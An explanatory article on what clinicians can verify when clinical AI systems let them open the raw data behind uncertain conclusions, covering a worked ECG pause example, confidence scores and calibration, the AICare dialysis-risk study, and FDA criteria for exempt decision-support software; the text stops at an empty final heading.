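# Raw-data views for reviewing uncertain AI decisions in medicine: what clinicians can verify and what they cannot

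## What a raw-data view shows and what a reviewer can check with it

Clinical AI systems take in medical data, such as heart tracings, tissue images or laboratory records, and return a conclusion for a clinician to act on. Some also let the clinician open the underlying data, in the hope that a person who can see the evidence will catch the software's mistakes, especially when the software's confidence is low. How many mistakes a person can catch this way depends on what the screen shows and which question they are using it to answer. Heart monitoring is a good first example because there are few steps between the data and the conclusion, and most of them fit on one screen.

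### One pause, from voltage to report line

In this invented case, a 71-year-old woman has had two dizzy spells, and her cardiologist gives her a chest patch to wear for two weeks. The patch measures the voltage between two electrodes 200 times a second. Those voltages are the *raw data*, the recorded input that the model receives. In other specialties, the raw data would be pixels, sequencing reads or entries in a patient's record. Here they come to about 240 million numbers, more than anyone will look through.

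A neural network, a program that has learnt from many labelled recordings, then marks every QRS complex in the trace (the sharp spike that appears when the heart's lower chambers fire) and labels each beat, for example as "normal" or "early". On the ninth night it marks one normal beat at 7.4 seconds past 3:12 and the next at 10.6 seconds past. It also labels stretches of the trace by rhythm, and it labels the stretch between these two beats a pause. A simple rule subtracts the first beat time from the second, gets 3.2 seconds, and stores a rhythm episode because the interval is over the 3-second limit. The beat labels, the interval and the episode are all *intermediate results*, which the system computes between the raw data and its conclusion. The conclusion is one line in a report, "pause of 3.2 seconds".

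The cardiologist clicks on the line, which opens eight seconds of trace with the beat labels above the spikes. This screen is a *drill-down view*, which lets the reviewer move from an AI conclusion to the intermediate results and raw data behind it. The cardiologist's reading matters because a real pause could explain the dizzy spells and might lead to a pacemaker.

Real products have similar layers. On 29 May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the ZEUS Platform, iRhythm's software for recordings from its Zio monitors. In the summary published with the clearance (FDA, 2026), iRhythm describes a deep-learning module that annotates beats, beat types, runs of abnormal beats, rhythms and artifact (signals that do not come from the heart). "Pause >3 seconds" is one of its rhythm categories. Technicians review and edit the output, so the labels on a cardiologist's screen may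 be a technician's corrections rather than what the network produced. The treating clinician remains responsible for interpretation. Merck Manuals' *Ambulatory Electrocardiography (Holter and Event Monitors)* describes this combination of computer, technician and physician as usual for wearable monitors. According to a summary of an earlier ZEUS version, reproduced by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the clinician receives the findings with the matching stretch of electrocardiogram (ECG, the voltage trace).

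### Where the confidence score comes from

In the invented case, the report line has a small flag because the system's confidence in it was low. To get this confidence, the network first calculates a raw score for each label it could give the stretch of trace, for example 2.5 for "pause", 1.9 for "artifact" and 0 for "ordinary rhythm". A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives 0.61 for pause, 0.34 for artifact and 0.05 for ordinary rhythm. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a basic method that uses the largest of these numbers as the confidence, and the developer sets a threshold for it.

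*CRS-Triage* (2026), a model that triages patients from incomplete clinical evidence, uses a different method. It combines the margin between the two most likely answers, which would be 0.27 for this pause, with a separate estimate of uncertainty. If the resulting score reaches the threshold, the model issues a prediction. Otherwise, it passes the case on for further assessment.

With a threshold of 0.80, the pause at 0.61 is a *low-certainty case*: one on which the system's own confidence measure falls below a set threshold. Somebody chose that 0.80. At 0.60 the pause would have gone into the report without a flag, and at 0.95 the cardiologist would have many more strips to open. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which deals with identifying molecules rather than patients, gives the trade-off in general form. A stricter threshold lowers the error among the cases that the system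 still answers, and it also lowers coverage, the share of cases that the system answers at all. (iRhythm's summary mentions no confidence threshold, so the flag here is borrowed from systems of the *CRS-Triage* kind.)

*Deferral* means passing a case from the AI to a human because the system is unsure or a person is likely to do better. A threshold on the system's own confidence covers only the first reason. To act on the second, the designer also needs some estimate of how good the person is. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) contrasts its approach with methods that fit the model and the expert together, assuming the expert's accuracy is known. Its simpler approach leaves the expert out and tunes thresholds on a set of test cases.

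None of this makes 0.61 a 61% chance of being right. For that the scores need *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and accuracy: of the cases given 80% confidence, 80% are right. *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026), on the sorting of microscopic algae, treats calibration as a condition for any trustworthy threshold and gets it by rescaling the raw scores. If the developers of the heart monitor found their network overconfident and halved all its raw scores, the pause would come out at 0.49, artifact at 0.37 and ordinary rhythm at 0.14. "Pause" still wins, so the network's accuracy is the same as before, but the cardiologist sees a more modest number. Calibration is a property of many cases taken together, and nobody can check it from one strip. (How well such scores pick out the actual errors is an empirical matter.)

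### Ambiguous data and unfamiliar cases

A low score can arise in two ways. One is that the data are ambiguous. For example, the strip might contain a small bump in the middle of the gap that could be a weak heartbeat or a twitch of the chest muscle, and no amount of further training would enable the network to distinguish them. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) call this aleatoric uncertainty in *The Clinician's Veto*, a paper on AI that prescribes drugs, and describe it as irreducible. Poor recordings and complicated patients also cause this kind of uncertainty.

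The other source of uncertainty is a case unlike the training data, which the same paper calls epistemic uncertainty. Joshua Cooper, a heart-rhythm specialist at Temple University Hospital, shows an example in a teaching video, *Telemetry Tips Electrical Artifacts*. The ECG has two sets of spikes that run independently of each other, at times only 110 milliseconds apart. That spacing would mean 545 beats a minute, which one heart cannot produce. The patient had two hearts because surgeons had implanted a donor heart and left the original in place. A network trained only on people with one heart would have no sound basis for any label here. Other cases are far more common, such as a patient from a group with few members in the training set, which is the example in *Before the Clinic* (2025), or an image from an unfamiliar scanner. *Position Paper* (2025), which argues for combining explanations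 with uncertainty estimates in medical AI, treats inputs far from the training data and limited training as separate sources of uncertainty. Their practical meaning for a reviewer is close enough to treat them together.

A single confidence score does not show whether the uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data or from unfamiliarity. Suppose the developers train two networks for the same task and average their answers. If both give the pause 0.6, both scores indicate that the strip is hard to read. If one gives 0.95 and the other 0.25, the average is also 0.6, but the networks disagree, as tends to happen where the training data were thin. Variance is one way to separate the two sources of uncertainty, and *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) describes it as one of two common frameworks. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*,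 the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the total is 0.24 in both cases. When the networks agree, all of the 0.24 lies within them and counts as ambiguity in the data. When they disagree, about 0.12 lies within them and still counts as ambiguity, while the other 0.12 or so lies between them and counts as unfamiliarity.

How much a drill-down view helps depends on why the network is uncertain. If the strip is ambiguous, the cardiologist will find it ambiguous too, and a second recording may help more than studying the first one for longer. If the strip is merely unlike the network's training data, a person may find it easy to read, particularly one who knows from the patient's history about the second heart. LaRocco and colleagues propose showing competing options for an ambiguous case and no AI recommendation for one unlike the training data, because a suggestion without a validated basis does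 the most harm to a reader inclined to follow it.

### Input, conclusion, process

The cardiologist now has the strip open. "Checking the AI" could mean three separate things.

In an *input check*, the reviewer checks that the data belong to the right patient, are complete and are of usable quality. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that the output alert the clinician to problems such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". In a *conclusion check*, the reviewer judges from the data whether the AI's conclusion is correct, however the model reached it. In a *process check*, the reviewer judges whether the model reached its conclusion for the reasons the display gives.

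For this pause, the input check is mainly a check for a loose electrode. If an electrode loses contact with the skin, the recorder stops picking up the heart's signal, and the trace can look as though the heart had stopped. The lost contact also leaves marks on the trace. Cooper describes a large square wave, cut off at the top or bottom of the channel, then a slope back towards the baseline, after which the heart's rhythm reappears. HMP Global Learning Network's *New Ground Ancient Artifacts* shows a similar pattern on a recorder implanted under the skin, with an abrupt jump and decay just before the flat line and another just before the beats return.

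An overloaded amplifier leaves subtler signs. *Broadening the Differential of Pseudo–Atrioventricular Block* (Vernacchia, Sciarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracing that at first looked like a serious conduction fault in the heart. The apparent pause was perfectly flat, without the faint wobble visible everywhere else in the tracing, and it ended in a T wave (the hump that appears as the lower chambers recover from a beat) with no beat before it. A heart cannot recover from a beat it never made, so the gap had to be in the recording.

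The invented strip has none of these marks. The faint wobble continues through the gap, there is no square wave, and no T wave appears on its own. Cooper also uses calipers to mark a regular rhythm across a noisy stretch and check whether the true beats continue beneath the noise. This patient's beats come every 1.2 seconds before the gap, so if the heart had kept that rhythm without the recording showing it, beats would have fallen 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6 seconds after the last visible one. The next visible beat comes at 3.2 seconds, which does not fit that rhythm. A reviewer can conclude from both checks that the recording is sound and the pause is real.

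That answers the input check and the conclusion check in one look, but they are still separate checks, because the input can pass when the conclusion is wrong. For example, the recording might be good, but the network might have failed to mark a small QRS complex in the middle of the gap.

The strip cannot show who wore the patch, so the cardiologist relies on the serial number that the clinic registered. A single-channel patch also provides less evidence than a hospital monitor. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* lists what its investigators accepted as proof that an alarm for a stopped heart was false, including a QRS complex in any one of seven leads and a steady pulse waveform at the matching rate. The patch records neither a second lead nor a pulse waveform. The cardiologist can decide this strip, but some others from the patch will stay undecided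 however carefully the cardiologist reads them.

The process is much harder to check. The cardiologist can measure the gap on the screen, get 3.2 seconds and confirm that the rule subtracted correctly. But the rule only measured the gap. The network labelled it "pause" rather than "artifact", and the strip shows almost nothing about why. Two networks could both score this pause at 0.61 for different reasons. One might respond to the faint wobble that persists when the electrode is still attached, and the other to the slow heart rate beforehand, because slow rates happened to occur with real pauses in its training recordings. The strip, the labels and the report line would be identical for both. The difference is harmless tonight, but if another patient with a slow heart rate rolls over in bed and loosens an electrode, the network that relies on heart rate may well report a pause. A cardiologist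 who had confirmed a hundred of that network's correct pauses would have had no warning of this error.

Some systems try to fill this gap with an *attribution*, a score or coloured map that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. On the strip, it might be a red tint over the flat stretch. The cardiologist wants a *faithful explanation*, one that correctly describes what determined the model's output, but the tint is an estimate and could mark a plausible part of the strip when something else determined the output.

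The heart strip is also an unusually easy example, because a trained reader can see the shape of its 1,600 voltages at once. A whole genome or a tissue slide with a billion pixels is a *high-dimensional input* in the full sense, with so many values that a person cannot examine them, or their combinations, one by one. For such inputs, a reviewer may be unable to do even the conclusion check unless the part that matters is something a person can see.

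### The disagreement about the reviewer

Clinicians who can check the raw data may still not do so. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough checking. The FDA separates errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt came. A cardiologist who glances at a loose-electrode strip, sees the word "pause" and refers the patient for a pacemaker makes an error of commission. If the system failed to label a real pause at 5:40 the same morning, and the cardiologist never scrolled that far, the cardiologist makes an error of omission. A screen that opens only from report lines does nothing to prevent this second error.

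People who work on clinical AI disagree about whether showing clinicians the raw data makes them an effective check on the AI. The pause example is roughly the case that it does. The strip is evidence independent of the network's output, cardiologists could read strips long before there were networks, and anyone with the training can plainly see that a label over a square wave is wrong. On the other side, *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, cautions, "Human presence does not automatically constitute effective oversight." It argues that automation bias can turn a clinician from an independent evaluator into someone who confirms the machine's output as a matter of procedure, and that real supervision requires knowledge, authority, time, information and independence. A drill-down view supplies information but not time, and it may do little for independence, since the cardiologist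 had already read "pause of 3.2 seconds" when the strip came up.

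## The case for letting clinicians inspect the evidence

A person would need many hours to find a 3.2-second pause in two weeks of heartbeats, but only a few seconds to confirm it once the software has opened the right strip. The case for showing clinicians the data rests on this difference in effort. The AI searches the data, and the clinician checks what it finds and rejects wrong answers. This works only if the evidence on the screen is enough to determine whether the AI is right.

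### Answers that are easy to check

The computer scientists Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation of an AI's advice helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets them verify whether the answer is correct. Their test of helpfulness is "complementary performance", in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The comparison with the AI alone matters because, when the AI is more accurate than the person, any explanation that persuades people to agree with it will raise their scores, even if they never catch a mistake.

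Their example of an easy check is a maze. An AI says that a maze has a route from entrance to exit. With only that answer, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. (The check works in one direction only, because a bad route does not prove that no good one exists.)

If the question is instead which of three exits is nearest, a single drawn route helps much less, because the person still has to find the other two. Fok and Weld expect that drawing all three would help, though they did not test this. Much of diagnosis resembles this second problem. A fever and a raised white cell count are good evidence for pneumonia and also for several other infections, so a clinician who sees only the evidence for the AI's top diagnosis still has to do most of the work of comparing it with the alternatives.

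Highlighting source text can help readers verify one AI answer and mislead them about another. Suppose an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives Ulm as his birthplace. That sentence is enough for the reader to verify the answer. Now suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader who checks only the highlights will agree with the wrong answer. A prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend is even harder to check, because nothing in the file settles it.

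Verification can make even a poor adviser useful. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who sorts images correctly 80% of the time gets help from an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they accept its answer then and sort the other 90% of images themselves. Together they are right 82% of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80), compared with 80% for the person alone.

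Fok and Weld cite 29 results from earlier experiments as evidence. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow verification. Together they failed to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone in 21 of these, and in the remaining three, people did as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. The split is clean enough to be suspicious, since Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification when they already knew the results. None of the five successes is medical, and the one study of sepsis treatment is among the failures.

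These experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the AI systems they tested are outdated. A newer result is consistent with them. In 2026, Digital Health Insights reported on a *Nature Medicine* study of skin-lesion diagnosis in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

Fok and Weld concede that for most tasks, no explanation makes an answer easy to verify. They include medical applications among the tasks where the usual explanations fail, because those explanations only show which features influenced the model. This can occasionally reveal an error, such as when a lung-cancer model highlights a mark outside the lung. But the display looks fine if the model is wrong for a plausible reason. And when a model reaches the right answer for a bad reason, a clinician who notices this still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

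An advocate of raw-data views can accept nearly all of this, because the failures in the list mostly come from displays of how the model weighed its inputs, like the red tint over the heart tracing. The tracing itself is more like the sentence about Ulm. A strip would show a real pause even if the network chose it for a bad reason, which is why Fok and Weld rank verifiability above faithfulness when only one decision is at stake. The argument is therefore strongest where the finding is visible in the data and the clinician is trained to see it, and it applies much less to forecasts.

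### Blame without the means to check

A second argument is about fairness. In most decision-support software, the system recommends an action and the clinician decides whether to take it. Hussain, Iacovides and Lawton (2024) object in *Development and Translation of Human-AI Interaction Models into Working Prototypes* that this arrangement can reduce the clinician's involvement and make care less centred on the patient. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, also credit them with the claim that clinicians become "liability sinks" unless they can explore the underlying data, because they are responsible for errors they could neither understand nor prevent.

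*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes how clinicians in England and Wales could absorb liability for AI developers' mistakes, as a heat sink draws heat away from the other parts of a machine. By its account, a patient suing the developer has to identify and prove a defect in the product, which is slow and expensive when the product is an opaque model. The product liability rules date from 1987 and appear not to cover software sold without hardware. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the clinician's employer, who has to answer for the clinician's fault, can afford to pay. The clinician is therefore the easier target even if the mistake began with the developer.

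Clinicians can't avoid the risk of blame by ignoring the AI either. Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* reports the view of Medical Protection, an organisation that protects doctors in such disputes, that clinicians may face an allegation of negligence if they reject good AI advice and may be blamed if they follow bad advice. Medical Protection has an obvious interest here, and its foundation paid for the research by Hussain, Lawton and their colleagues, but clinicians do face this dilemma.

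One proposal is to change what the AI shows clinicians. For a patient with diabetes, instead of telling the doctor to start insulin, it might predict the blood results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, or highlight the data that most influenced the model's output. The University of York's *Doctor Says No* describes a test of six designs, including one that gave an explanation without a recommendation, in 63 simulated consultations between doctors and actors playing patients. The AI was fake, but the doctors believed it was real until afterwards.

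Letting clinicians inspect the data may not protect them from blame, though. The team's white paper, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, reports that the clinicians and the actors all expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. A court could disagree, but Lawton and colleagues had already acknowledged that their designs might not remove liability. They expect clinicians to accept liability more readily for decisions they understand and control.

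The argument also does not hold for one of Lawton and colleagues' own examples, in which a clinician does not know that the insulin system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Seeing every blood result in one patient's record would not reveal this, because the problem only shows up across many patients. A data view might even weaken the clinician's legal position. If the record contained a clue, a claimant's lawyer can point out that the clinician could have seen it with one click.

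### What AICare puts on the screen

AICare, built by Zhu and colleagues, is a good example because it has several layers that clinicians can inspect. It estimates the risk of death within a year for people on dialysis for kidney failure, and the risk of spontaneous birth before 37 weeks for women expecting twins. Clinicians consulted early in its development rejected a single risk score because it did not show how the patient had reached that level of risk.

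The kidney model's input is small by the standards of medical AI. At the regional hospital in the study, the model uses 33 measurements that change over time, and patients average about six and a half visits. That makes roughly 210 values per patient, or fewer if some are missing. A clinician can read that many values, but holding them in mind while looking for trends is harder.

In an invented example, a dialysis patient's predicted risk has climbed from 20% to 60% over four visits. The first view shows this climb as a curve, overlaid with the most influential laboratory results. Hovering over a visit shows the exact risk and the main results from that day. A larger marker means the model gave that result more importance.

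The second view lists all the risk factors for the latest visit, with the most important first in each category, and shows each factor's value, unit and importance percentage. Suppose albumin, a blood protein, heads the list at 31 grams per litre. Clicking on it overlays the patient's albumin history on the risk curve, so the clinician can see whether albumin fell as the risk rose. The clinician can thus go from the 60% risk estimate to the importance of albumin, and from there to the laboratory values.

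The third view is a written summary from DeepSeek, a large language model. It names the key factors, describes the risk and suggests what to look into. DeepSeek receives the predicted risk, the importance weights and the values from the last visit, but the prompt excludes concrete numbers from its advice. This makes the text harder to check, because a clinician who reads that albumin is worryingly low has to go back to the list to find out how low it is.

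The fourth view compares the patient with others. AICare runs the model on a random sample of 100 patients and plots each factor's value against its importance and the predicted risk. The plot can show that the model usually predicts high risk when albumin is low, but because it shows predictions rather than outcomes, it does not show how many of those patients died. An obstetrician in the study thought that engineers validating the model were more likely than clinicians to use this view, and that seems right.

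### How the importance percentages arise

The percentages come from *attention*, a technique that sets how much of each input a network uses. AICare first gives every measurement its own small recurrent network, which processes the values visit by visit and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers. A second stage combines information across these summaries, so a potassium result can count for more when creatinine is also high. The model then forms an overall summary of the patient and uses it as a query, in effect weighting each factor by how much it matters for someone in this condition.

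In standard attention, the network gives each factor's summary a raw score for how well it matches the query. Softmax, the formula behind the heart pause's confidence score, turns these scores into weights. For example, if there were only three factors, with scores of 2 for albumin, 1 for potassium and 0 for sodium, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies each factor's summary by its weight, adds the results and calculates the risk from the total. It repeats this for every visit, so a factor can matter little at first and a great deal during a crisis.

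A weight of 67% has no plus or minus sign, so the clinician cannot tell from it whether albumin raised or lowered the predicted risk. It also does not show what the risk would have been with a normal result. Whether such weights accurately reflect what determined the output is a separate dispute. The underlying albumin trend is a measurement, which the clinician can interpret without the model.

### Sixteen clinicians, ten cases each

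Zhu and colleagues tested AICare with 16 people at three hospital sites, 13 in nephrology and three in obstetrics. Most were doctors, but the group included two nurses, two medical students and an intern. Each participant assessed ten real, anonymised cases from their own specialty, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the record. Nine of the 16 used AICare first. The researchers knew how each case had turned out and deliberately included some that the model had got wrong. During training, they warned all participants that the AI could make mistakes.

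For each case, participants chose one of four risk bands and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After each set of five cases, they filled in a standard questionnaire on mental workload.

| Measure | Static record | AICare | People measured | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0–100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 16 | 0.023 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 16 | 0.018 |
| Seconds per case | 113 | 118 | 12 | 0.774 |
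| Accuracy | 62.5% | 72.5% | 8 | 0.619 |

Workload fell and confidence rose by amounts that chance alone would rarely produce. The accuracy figures cover only the eight participants from the regional hospital. With five cases each, they made 40 judgements per condition, so the ten-point difference is between 29 correct answers and 25. Zhu and colleagues call accuracy comparable, which is fair if "comparable" isn't taken to mean "the same". If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of about 37.

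The model by itself got eight of the ten regional cases right. At 72.5%, the clinicians using it did better than clinicians without it and worse than the model alone, so on these figures AICare did not reach complementary performance. (The case counts are also uncertain. One table in the paper lists five deaths among the ten cases, but the model's reported error rates fit only three.)

### Senior checkers and junior readers

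Screen recordings from 12 participants suggest that senior and junior clinicians used AICare differently. The nine seniors hovered over the risk curve an average of 2.13 times, compared with 0.60 for the three juniors, and moved between the patient's history and current results 1.69 times, compared with 0.40. They also paged further down the list of factors. Seniors took about 18 seconds longer per case with AICare than without it. Juniors took about 36 seconds less, but with only three of them, that difference could easily be chance.

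Zhu and colleagues describe the seniors' behaviour as "adversarial verification", in which the expert challenges the prediction, and say that the juniors used the display as a scaffold for their own analysis. The juniors may instead have checked less, and Zhu and colleagues themselves warn that junior clinicians may come to accept the output passively. At the regional hospital, the seniors' accuracy rose from 56% to 80% with the tool (six more correct answers), while the juniors' fell from 73% to 60% (two fewer). Neither change was statistically significant, though the pattern is what one would expect if checking the data is what makes the tool useful.

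The paper also uses the label "junior" inconsistently. It defines juniors as having up to five years' experience, but its participant table lists only one such person at the regional hospital, while its accuracy results include three. Hovering the mouse over the chart is weak evidence of checking, since someone may hover because the chart is hard to read. Several participants called it messy or overwhelming when it showed many results at once.

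In the interviews, one attending physician who usually looked at albumin and potassium said that the model's emphasis on sodium and a hormone had "opened up my thinking" and that she would consult the literature. An obvious contradiction, however, destroyed trust. The written summary named digestive disease as a concern for a patient whose record showed a value of zero for it, and a chief physician said that a doctor cannot trust a conclusion that goes against common sense. Access to the data clearly succeeded in this case, because the record showed that the summary was wrong.

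Other objections were less conclusive. Another chief physician distrusted the model because it prioritised cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, where conventional knowledge did not support doing so. An associate chief nurse suspected that it gave too much weight to uric acid. Either may have been right, but they were comparing the model's weights with their own expectations, and the record could not show whether those weights were correct. An unusual weight might be an error, or it might reflect a pattern the clinician did not know about.

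An obstetrician asked how the system filled in missing input values. AICare carries the patient's last result forward, or uses the median from the training data if there is no earlier result. A flat stretch in the model's input may therefore mean that nobody took a measurement.

### The same record on both screens

Zhu and colleagues compared AICare with a static summary that contained the same core information (demographics, visits and laboratory results), so clinicians could see these data in both conditions. AICare added predictions, importance scores, a written summary and interactive charts all at once, and any of these could have caused the fall in workload. A plain chart of albumin over time, with no AI behind it, might have reduced workload as much.

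The study can show that clinicians will open the evidence when a tool makes it easy, that they find this less tiring than reading tables, and that some of them catch contradictions by doing it. It cannot show that access to the data improves decisions, because both groups had access. It also cannot show that inspecting the data catches the model's wrong predictions, because the accuracy figures combine cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, and the digestive-disease error was in the summary, not the risk estimate.

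The study does not show whether the rise in confidence was a benefit. Zhu and colleagues see it as a benefit of being able to verify the AI's evidence, and they may be right if clinicians had been too hesitant before. But clinicians who become more confident without becoming more accurate are also less likely to ask for another test or a colleague's opinion.

AICare is a hard case for the verification argument because it predicts whether a dialysis patient will die within a year. That is closer to predicting reoffending than to identifying a pause on a heart strip. Falling albumin supports the prediction but cannot confirm it. A better test of data access would use a finding that the record can confirm or rule out, show all participants the same AI conclusion, and let only half of them open the data behind it. It would also report results separately for cases where the AI was wrong, as experiments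 with deliberately wrong AI advice do, because only those cases contain an AI error to catch.

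## What regulators expect a clinician to be able to review

In December 2016, the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempted certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, partly on condition that clinicians can review the basis for its advice themselves. The European Union instead made human oversight a duty for most medical AI. Both sets of rules describe what the clinician should be able to see or do.

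### Four conditions for an exemption

The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (one that tests samples such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system such as a heart monitor.
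2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, which can be about the patient or more general, such as a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

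Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device, which the FDA can regulate. All four concern what the software is intended to do, so criterion 4 is about what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do. A developer could meet it even if most clinicians never opened the evidence.

The FDA first published a final interpretation of the criteria in 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics complained that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. The agency revised it on 6 January 2026, making changes that Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls incremental. The current version, the FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026, made a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet Criterion 4 in other ways if clinicians can still review the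 basis for the advice.

### What developers should disclose

For Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients. Developers should also list the inputs the software needs and explain how to obtain them, why they matter and what data quality is required. They should describe in plain language the general method (such as an expert panel or machine learning), the data it relies on and the results of the studies that validated it. The FDA expects this information however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary.

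Most of that information is about the software rather than the patient, and it can reveal problems that no patient's record would show. For example, clinicians could learn from a summary of performance by ethnic group that the insulin system is less accurate for some of their patients.

For each patient, the output should include the relevant information and identify what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted input values. The FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to that patient, for instance by matching the patient's results to the criteria in a guideline. Warnings about missing values help with the input check, and the patient's information helps with the conclusion check. The explanation of the logic is meant to support the process check, which is realistic when the software follows a written guideline. If the software is a neural network, the developer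 can list the variables that supposedly mattered most, but the clinician can't easily confirm that they did.

Two of the FDA's examples show that disclosure can determine whether a program is a device. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other ranks treatments for depression, both using outcomes from a database of clinical studies. The chemotherapy program meets Criterion 4 because it identifies the studies that best match the patient and gives the clinician the full reports, with a brief summary of each study's strength. The depression program doesn't identify the best-matching studies or provide the full reports, so it is a device.

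A third program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the written findings rather than the image. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and publishes a summary of its performance. It still does not meet regulators' expectations, because the clinician cannot tell which parts of the record it uses, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

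However, the FDA warns against information overload. It recommends that developers prioritize the information that matters most for the decision and make further detail available as appropriate. This comes close to describing a drill-down view, and it fits the complaints about AICare's crowded charts.

### When there is no time to review

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails Criterion 4 no matter how much it discloses. The FDA reasons that the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the recommendation, and that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently.

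In one example, a program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for it. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it becomes a device that the FDA does intend to oversee, even though the inputs are the same and the clinician can read them just as easily.

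Another program uses a radiologist's written findings and the information recorded at admission to indicate whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre. It doesn't analyse the scan, but it is still a device because the decision is urgent. The FDA can therefore require evidence about the software itself, so that the patient's safety depends less on a review the doctor may not have time to do.

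### One potassium result and a glucose trace

Criterion 1 instead excludes software because of the type of data it uses. A potassium result of 4.0 millimoles per litre in a patient's record counts as medical information because it is a single number with an accepted meaning, which one doctor could mention to another in conversation. Software can use it to recommend treatment options and remain exempt if it meets the other criteria.

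A continuous glucose monitor, by contrast, measures a patient's glucose repeatedly through the day. The FDA calls this a pattern, which it defines as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal. Software that analyses the monitor's readings every 30 minutes and notifies a clinician of possible low blood sugar is therefore a device. A single glucose result from a laboratory would be medical information, like the potassium result.

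The potassium result also comes from regulated software, because a program that converts the electrochemical response of a blood sample into a potassium level fails Criterion 1. The exempt program uses only the finished number, so regulators do not expect its reviewer to check the measurement itself.

The FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single measurement and a continuous one, and its examples show roughly where it draws the line:

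| Input to the software | Treatment under Criterion 1 |
|---|---|
| One laboratory result for potassium or glucose | Medical information |
| Daily blood panel for a hospital patient | Medical information |
| Average number of steps walked per day | Medical information |
| Mutation result from an FDA-authorised cancer test | Medical information |
| File listing a patient's genetic variants | Pattern |
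| Troponin (a marker of heart damage) measured repeatedly over 24 hours | Pattern |
| Hourly heart rate and blood oxygen readings | Pattern |
| Five consecutive intervals between heartbeats | Pattern |

AICare's input, laboratory results from several visits, would probably be exempt. The case is close, though, because even a few troponin results from a single day count as a pattern.

### What the line does and does not imply

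Criterion 1 concerns the type of data, and the FDA notes only that products using images or waveforms "have been regulated as devices for many years". The text does not support reading the criterion as a judgement that clinicians cannot check such data.

The five heartbeat intervals are the clearest evidence against that reading. They are only five numbers, and a cardiologist could see at a glance whether they were irregular. The FDA treats them as a pattern because of how frequently the monitor samples them. The invented 3.2-second pause is simpler still, and software that detects it is also a device. (Long waveforms and genetic sequences can be hard for people to review, but that is not the test Criterion 1 applies.)

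US law allows a clinician's review to take the place of device regulation only when the inputs are discrete and well understood and the decision can wait. Software that analyses images, waveforms or sequences does not qualify for this exemption, however good its view of the raw data. For example, the ZEUS heart-monitoring software went through FDA clearance even though the cardiologist receives the matching stretch of tracing with each finding. Developers may still have good reasons to add a drill-down view to such products.

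Once a person or an authorised product has described an image in words, the FDA counts the description as medical information. Its examples include a radiology report of a "BIRADS category 4 lesion" (a suspicious finding in the breast) and a summary saying that detection software has made twelve annotations. An exempt program could base a recommendation on either description. To let the clinician review its inputs, the program would need to show the description but not necessarily the image. If the radiologist had misread the mammogram, the clinician could review everything on the screen without finding the error.

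This route may become more important as language models take on more radiology paperwork. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that William Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, expects the 2026 revision to have little effect on traditional radiology AI, because software that analyses images directly is still a device.

### What cleared imaging products showed

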